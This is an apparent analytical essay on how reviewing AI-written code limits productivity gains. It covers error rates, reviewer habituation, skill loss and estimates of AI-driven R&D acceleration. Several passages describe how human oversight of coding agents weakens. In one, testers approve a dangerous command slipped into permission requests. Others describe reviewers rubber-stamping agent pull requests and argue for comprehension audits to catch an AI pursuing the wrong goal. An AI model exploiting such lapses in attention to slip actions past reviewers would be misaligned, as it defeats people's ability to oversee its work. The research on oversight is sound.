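Overhead per task falls by more than a third, while the developer's daily overhead more than triples. The developer is still better off because output nearly doubles, but measuring only the share of time spent on prompting and checking would make the new agent look worse. Colleagues also have nearly twice as many changes to review.

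Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If each fix took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. That is far less than four years, but without Claude those five weeks of checking would not have been needed. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

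Developers may also delegate larger tasks as agents improve. The risk of error builds up over a longer task, as it does over a chain of steps, so an agent that gets one-hour tasks right 95% of the time might get eight-hour tasks right only 66% of the time. A developer who responds to better agents by delegating whole features will find errors about as often as before, and will have more code to search for them.

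Some signs suggest that people are giving Claude Code larger pieces of work. The estimated value of an average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for similar work, rose 27% over the seven months in which the share of debugging fell. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted runs went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. But the median run stayed at about 45 seconds, so most people were still giving it small pieces of work.

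Teams may also check less because they have run out of time, rather than because the agents have become reliable enough to need less checking. Osmani cites March 2026 data from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use. The number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31%, and Osmani stresses that nobody decided to stop reviewing. Incidents per pull request more than tripled. If teams had skipped only unnecessary checks, incidents shouldn't have risen so much, although teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways.

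### Rare errors and fading attention

The calculations so far assume that a check catches 90% of errors however rare they are, but people may become less careful when they seldom find anything. If an agent is wrong 30 times in 100, a 90% catch rate lets three errors reach the customer. If a more reliable agent is wrong only five times in 100 but the developer's catch rate drops to 40%, three errors still reach the customer.

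Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how closely people watch an agent's actions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

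The testers had no code of their own to lose, and approving a command takes a different kind of attention from reading a diff. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But the programmer Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real". In normal use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. They evidently don't approve everything by reflex, but they pay less attention to requests that seldom need refusing than to plans that often need changing.

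In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much attention people paid to the code itself. Each of 36 people supervised an agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and failed the automated checks on two others. On the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, such as a mistake on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

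Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with coding agents made no difference to how often participants fixed them.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When the hidden defect came directly after a task that had failed its checks, participants caught it 12 times out of 24. When a correct task came in between, they caught it once in 11 attempts. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after the researchers showed them their earlier results, but developers at work may wait months for such feedback.

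If real developers catch only 39% of the faults that pass the tests, a 15-minute check of an agent that is right 95% of the time saves time only when a missed error would waste at least about 829 minutes, up from 393 before. Poor checking lets more errors through and makes checking less worthwhile, so it would make sense to improve the tests or to read fewer changes more carefully.

Reviewers on GitHub seem to become less strict with agent-written code as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell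 in the same projects.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the code more would have kept inspecting it as closely. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults, and the updates that all the agents received during the year may have improved their code. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't measure code quality directly.

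Anthropic's usage records suggest that people may instead change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be focusing their attention where they have learned that agents go wrong.

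### What developers learn when AI writes the code

Checking code also teaches the developer how it works, which makes later checks faster and repairs easier. If an agent is right 95% of the time and each missed error wastes 120 minutes, the 15-minute check takes about 12 minutes more than it saves on the current task. The check is still worthwhile if what the developer learns saves more than 12 minutes later.

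*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the experiment with the coding quiz mentioned earlier, measured how much people learn when AI helps them code. Its 52 participants were developers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. The other half coded by hand.

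After a warm-up without AI, all participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming but were told to finish the tasks as fast as possible.

The coders with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is statistically significant. The coders with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, although all of them completed both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not.

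The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think debugging had the widest gap because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them. They hadn't planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

AI saved so little time partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The study's design also played a part. In a 20-person pilot, the AI group was significantly faster, but the group without AI had lost time on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial. They had also changed recruitment platforms after two earlier pilots, in which a quarter to a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

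From screen recordings, they sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
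| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who had AI write everything were the fastest, but they learned much less than those who coded by hand. The two people who asked questions afterwards took about four and a half minutes longer but scored far higher. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and people who already understood more may have asked better questions. But the table suggests that developers don't have to choose between using AI and learning.

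The trial tested how people learn something new, so it doesn't show whether experienced developers forget what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require less from the user than a chat assistant does, but they didn't test one. They also didn't measure whether people with lower scores miss more errors in AI-written code. The results from Dissanayake and colleagues make that likely, since more skilled programmers caught more hidden defects.

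Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop in which hurried reviewers learn less about the codebase, which makes their later reviews less effective. But one of the practitioners whose opinions they collected thinks that reviewing AI-written changes trains people to spot subtle bugs. Both could be right, because reviewers learn from a change only if they study it rather than skim it.

### A passing bottleneck or a lasting one

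The best argument that the review bottleneck is temporary is that AI got better at writing code before it got better at reviewing it, and that its reviewing is now catching up. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers changes that had introduced known bugs and checked whether each bug appeared among the reviewer's five most serious comments. In public projects, the best reviewer in February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs, and a newer model in July caught 71.9%. The newer model also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the merge.

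These rates are far higher than the quarter to a third that most AI reviewers caught in earlier tests, but the benchmarks differ and this one doesn't count false alarms. Improvements in writing and reviewing code also compound. If an agent is right 95% of the time and an AI reviewer catches 72% of the remaining errors, which the agent then repairs, only 1.4% of changes are still wrong when a person first sees them. A 15-minute check would then save time only if a missed error led to more than about 21 hours of extra work. The remaining errors would probably be harder to find, which further weakens the case for human checking.

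Some people have largely stopped reading AI-generated code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher says that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. This shows that a leading lab can work without reading all its code, but not that doing so is safe.

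The opposing view is that people give better agents more and larger tasks, so the time saved on each check goes into further checks. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers do worse on large, mixed changes, which more capable agents are likely to produce. The reviewers' performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the wider project. Results on the company's code improved with newer models too, so this gap may also close. Anthropic's experience supports the opposing view so far. Human review became a new bottleneck there while its staff had to correct Claude less and less. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output eventually levels off unless review speeds up as well.

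Bodkin and colleagues give a reason for keeping some human review even if AI makes very few errors. They argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, and that people who don't understand an AI system's work are less likely to notice if it pursues the wrong goal. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line.

One proposal is for independent auditors to pick important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody can, releases that depend on the work stop until somebody understands it. Auditors would need to examine only a sample, and its size doesn't have to grow with the amount of code. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. But staff would have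 to keep up their understanding of everything an auditor might pick, so the company would be choosing to keep part of the overhead.

The two views conflict less if the amount of checking depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Developers will probably stop reading every change to routine code that is easy to test and repair, and the fall in corrections suggests that some of this reading is already unnecessary. They will probably keep checking for longer when a failure would do serious damage, because that code must be extremely reliable. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend matching the effort of human and AI review to the complexity of the change.

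To do this, a team has to estimate how much harm an error could do before anyone has read the change closely. The invoice fix looked low-stakes, and someone would have had to examine it to see that it also affected the tax report. A tool that reliably flagged such connections could save people a lot of reading even if agents made as many mistakes as before.

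## From faster coding to faster AI research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Working out how much faster the company's AI research went takes several more steps, because not every line is worth as much as before and researchers do more than write code. Coding uplift is how many times more code of equal value a person produces per hour of coding with AI. Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher achieves with AI across all their work. R&D speedup is how many times faster AI progress goes because of AI, with the supply of computing power held fixed. Review, debugging and rework can reduce all three.

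### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic reports that the amount of code merged per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines written, which removes one motive for padding code.

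In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. It asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should leave out most Cadillac tasks. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers in METR's research had overestimated how much AI helped them. Similarly, METR (2026) thought a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

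Human code review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as people produced more code. Employees working with capable models also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours review takes. The eightfold figure counts only code that has been through review, so a growing queue would lower it. But the figure doesn't account for the other work reviewers could have done in the time they spent reading code.

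### Estimates from outside Anthropic

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times faster. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. One version asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire.

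METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take by hand. If so, the 4x is closer to a gain in speed than to a gain in value, and it should be compared with METR's 3x.

METR's value figures may also be too high. Respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

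Epoch AI analysed the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each merged pull request without AI, then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

| Period | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unassisted work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
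| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to mid-June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No one can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a normal day, so the last column indicates large gains on some days. But on three quarters of the days in the latest period, the estimate was below 12 hours. The 2.0% for spring 2025 represents only two days, so the rise since autumn 2025 is better evidence than the comparison with a year earlier.

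The three models ranked the pull requests similarly but disagreed about how long they would take. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The method measures only what the engineers produced and doesn't subtract the time colleagues spent reviewing the code or repairing it later. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, since they may include Cadillac tasks.

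### From more code to more research

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code. He supposes that research output depends on two things, code (*C*) and everything else (*N*), such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues:

output = *C*^*b* × *N*^(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If they now produce *M* times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by the factor

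*U* = *M*^*b*

Kwa sets *b* at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. Researcher uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83x. METR used the same square-root formula in its example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Amdahl's law would give only 1.78x for an eightfold speedup of half the work, because it assumes that people do a fixed list of tasks. In Kwa's model, a researcher who finishes the coding early writes more code, which is useful but has diminishing value.

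The result depends heavily on *b*. If *b* is 29%, the share of time the 21 developers mentioned earlier spent writing code, the uplift would be 1.83x. If it is 53%, the share they spent writing, debugging and testing together, the uplift would be 3.01x. AI researchers may divide their time differently from ordinary developers, and Kwa says he is very uncertain about the share.

The formula also fixes how well code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa relaxes this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, the kind of number that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software releases. The lower σ is, the less use extra code is without more thinking and planning to go with it. Let *g* be the coding uplift. When researchers divide their time as productively as possible,

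*U* = [*b* × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

The first equation gives researcher uplift for a known coding uplift. Nobody has measured *g* at Anthropic, but *M* is 8, so the two equations together determine *g* and *U* for any value of σ.

| σ | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
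| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researcher uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller coding uplift explains the same output.

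The offset works so well partly because *M* happens to be 8, close to the value of about 7.4 (*e* squared) at which the offset is nearly exact. If the true increase in code were 4.4x, researcher uplift would range from about 2.2x to 2.0x as σ rose from 0.5 to 2, which is still fairly narrow. Knowing only the coding uplift would be much less informative, since an eightfold coding uplift gives a researcher uplift of 1.8x if σ is 0 and 4.5x if it is 2. Kwa therefore prefers to work from total code output.

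Kwa considers values of σ below about 0.5 implausible, because they would mean that researchers now spend hardly any time coding. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for software releases, which in Kwa's equations would require people to code more than 250 times faster than before. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, since research may differ from releasing software. Alternatively, Anthropic's staff may write more code than their research can use, in which case the eightfold rise is weaker evidence about their output than Kwa takes it to be.

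### Code that matters and code that doesn't

AI probably speeds up some kinds of coding more than others. A script that draws a quick chart needs little checking, whereas an error in the code for a large training run could waste weeks. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on the rest. For example, if AI makes low-stakes coding eight times as fast, it would make high-stakes coding twice as fast.

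| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

The uplift is lower than 2.83x because much of the additional code is low-stakes code, which is less valuable. The smaller the low-stakes share was originally, the higher the uplift, because the speedups must have been larger for total code to grow eightfold. The cube root is an assumption, and the results are also more sensitive to how well the two kinds of code can replace each other than the simpler model's results are to σ.

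### Why the estimate may be too high

AI-written code may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa uses data from METR's early 2025 trial, where ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their pull requests contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83x, which cuts the increase in code from 8x to about 4.4x. Researcher uplift then falls to 2.1x in the simple model and to between 1.84x and 2.08x in the model with two kinds of code.

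With the 47% increase from that trial's main analysis, the simple model gives an uplift of 2.3x instead. Kwa also argues that wordier code can't explain most of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, and output per person has more than tripled since then. To explain that, newer models would have to be far wordier than their predecessors, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't. But he adds that code might become more bloated once people no longer have time to read it.

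Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. AI might speed up such work more than 20-fold, even though the code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as code people used to write. If people choose sensibly, there is a limit to how low that value can go. Someone who could write one useful line by hand in the time it takes to produce 25 lines with AI would choose the AI code only if each line was worth at least a twenty-fifth as much.

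Researchers may not spend their time sensibly, though. Kwa's model bases the value of code on the time they spend producing it, but they may produce it because working with agents is fun or company policy. In that case, the eightfold rise partly reflects badly allocated time. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI on tasks where it slowed them down, so the same could be happening at Anthropic, although its staff have much more experience with the tools.

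Nate Rush, a co-author of that trial, agrees that a twofold researcher uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single metric. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the increase in real code is closer to 2.5x than 8x. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6x. Rush also questions which employees the figure covers. If most of the additional code comes from people who build products such as Claude Code, the figure is weak evidence about research.

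Two other considerations push the estimate up. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83x becomes 3.22x. Anthropic's figure is also an average for a quarter in which output was probably still growing. Kwa concludes that researcher uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree.

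### Adding the time spent on review

The eightfold figure already reflects part of the overhead. An engineer who spends the morning writing prompts and correcting an agent's mistakes merges less code that day. But reviewing other people's code takes time away from the rest of a researcher's work, and Kwa's model holds that work constant. Rework can even inflate the figure. If an engineer merges a function in April and replaces it in May because it was wrong, both versions count as output.

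The following example is illustrative and is not part of Kwa's analysis. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else. After allowing for wordiness, the researcher now produces 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of 2.1x. But reviewing colleagues' additional code and tracing faults in it takes up four of the 20 non-coding hours. Only 80% of the other work gets done, so the uplift is

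4.4^0.5 × 0.8^0.5 = 1.9x

In this model, losing a fifth of the non-coding time to review reduces the uplift by about a tenth. The uplift would be 1.6x if review took up 40% of that time, and would disappear only at about 77%. The formula treats everyone's hours as equally valuable, so the loss would be larger than it estimates if review fell mainly on the few people whose judgement the research depends on most.

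### From researchers to AI progress

Faster researchers still have to share a limited supply of computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the effect in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He suggests that the pace of AI R&D depends on the speed of researchers and the computing power available for experiments:

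R&D pace = *labour*^0.55 × *computing*^0.45

If researchers' speed and computing power both double, research goes twice as fast. If only the researchers speed up, the gain is smaller because they have to wait for experiments or run fewer per idea. With an uplift of 1.9x and no additional computing power, the R&D speedup is 1.9^0.55, or about 1.4x.

Greenblatt's next step is to convert the R&D speedup into a speedup of overall AI progress. He attributes about two thirds of progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, and he assumes that faster research doesn't make the runs larger. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of ⅔ × the R&D speedup + ⅓. The table applies both steps to the estimates so far.

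| Basis | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup | Speedup of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's median estimate | 4x | 2.14x | 1.76x |
| Kwa's simple model | 2.83x | 1.77x | 1.51x |
| The same, with wordier code | 2.10x | 1.50x | 1.34x |
| The same, with a fifth of non-coding time lost to review | 1.88x | 1.41x | 1.28x |
| Greenblatt's own guess | 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would make the R&D speedup in the fourth row 1.21x or 1.55x. That range is wider than the gap between the third and fourth rows, so uncertainty about computing power matters more here than whether review takes up a fifth of researchers' other time.

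Greenblatt wrote the piece because Anthropic had reported the 4x figure without explaining what it meant. If AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, he would expect it to take over coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years. The main reason is that AI would already be much more capable than he had thought. But he considers a gain that large very unlikely, and his low-confidence guess is 1.55x. He points out that other definitions give higher numbers for the same situation. For example, last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, but the company would then have chosen different work.

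In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview (a system card describes a new model's abilities and risks) that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling of AI progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. It estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Greenblatt disputes that estimate, since by his formula a doubling takes a researcher uplift of only about 5.3x. Kwa gives 3.5x because he leaves out the step for larger training runs. With either figure, a high researcher uplift is compatible with a much smaller effect on AI progress, so Anthropic's 4x doesn't contradict its "well short of".

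### Errors in research code

The eightfold figure covers only code that Anthropic has merged into its codebase. Researchers also write scripts to run a single experiment or analyse its results, and they often use them without opening a pull request. The researcher may be the only person who ever reads such a script, and if an agent wrote it, perhaps nobody does. Anthropic's leaders estimate that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code when they include scripts and experimental code, compared with over 80% of merged code.

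Skipping review is often sensible for code that someone will run once and delete, but an error can spoil an experiment without making the program crash. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, and the agent's script accidentally puts some of the test problems into the training data. The program runs normally and the score goes up. The accountant in the missing invoice example knew what the spreadsheet should contain, but nobody knows the right score here because the experiment was meant to find it, so the researcher could mistake the error for a discovery.

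The waste can be much larger than the time it takes to correct the script. At illustrative prices of $2 per chip per hour and $200 per hour of a researcher's time, a spoiled two-day run on 64 chips wastes about $6,100 of computing, equal to roughly 31 hours of the researcher's work. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, the researcher should spend 15 minutes reading the script if the agent is right 95% of the time, and even at 99% the check is just about justified. The team might also build on the false result for months, or abandon a good idea because a bug made it look useless.

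Wasted experiments reduce the R&D speedup because they use up computing power as well as labour. If errors in AI-written code spoil a tenth of the experiments that would otherwise have been sound, the useful supply of computing falls by 10%. In Greenblatt's formula, that reduces the speedup from 1.41x to 1.35x. People make such errors too, so only the additional ones count towards this loss. Nobody has published how often errors in human-written or AI-written code spoil experiments.

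Researchers can catch silent errors without reading every line of code. They can check that the program reproduces a known result before trying anything new, run it on a tiny example, or have someone else write it independently. With agents, these checks take much less work. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can rerun the analysis behind a published paper, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months. But rerunning a paper's original code would also repeat any error in it.

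### Checking the results of research

AI has made the most visible progress on research tasks that can be scored automatically. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x. By April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. A timer and tests are enough to judge the result, so a person has to check very little. Anthropic cautions that the large multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was and do not measure how much faster real training would become.

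METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on a similar task with people in charge. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. These times include writing prompts and checking results. However, the experiment compares two generations of AI, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand. It also leaves out later review, and the task again has an automatic score.

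Checking takes more judgement when the question is open. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The solution then failed to transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and no one could have predicted this from the score.

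Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can decide what to do next in a research session. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had models suggest an alternative. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A researcher can't tell in advance whether their choice is a good one or a wrong turn, so somebody still has to compare the options.

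Epoch AI has tested how close AI models come to doing its own research and office work. In February 2026, AI failed all of the several regular tasks that researcher Anson Ho gave it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger test that followed, with tasks such as planning a research project and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The tasks had changed since Ho's attempt, so the results don't show how quickly the models improved.

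Epoch AI reported that the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed in the more open-ended parts of the work. In the November test mentioned earlier, Hong found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. A reviewer cannot tell by rerunning the code whether a research plan addresses a useful question or whether a report has missed the main result. Someone has to know the subject and study the data to judge that.

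Hong and colleagues say grading these tasks takes more work than running most benchmarks. A company that uses agents for open-ended research has to do similar grading on every result it plans to rely on, although it can read minor results less carefully.

### How much faster progress has become

Researchers can measure whether new models improve faster than they used to, instead of adding up AI's effects on each part of the work. Since April, Anthropic's public statements have moved closer to reporting that AI has doubled the speed of research. In July, Anthropic wrote in Claude Opus 5's system card that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version of the report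 put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read that version, calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators.

According to the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's effect on internal research was what Anthropic's "current trends" would predict. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, later that month, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x. In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because METR had just estimated that progress at the company was almost twice as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed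 the threshold.

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he wanted. His comment describes what the model can do but not how much it speeds up OpenAI's research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models gives 1.4x. The estimate comes from eleven weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data.

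METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. If 80% of the additional 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is well above the 1.28x in the illustration with wordier code and extra review. By Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of that size would require a researcher uplift of about 3.8x, which is close to the staff's own estimate.

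Several things could explain the difference. The illustration leaves out any help AI gives outside coding, and it uses code from the second quarter, before the newest models. Greenblatt's exponent for labour may also be too low. METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in messier work. If the 1.4x that includes other developers' models is more accurate, AI's share is about 1.3x, which agrees with the illustration. METR's margin of error is wide enough to include both.

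METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Review could still reduce the gain from faster coding without preventing that acceleration. Anthropic's growing use of automated review may also have eased the review bottleneck since the spring. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much review slows the company's research. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz reports that this included METR's analysis of bottlenecks.
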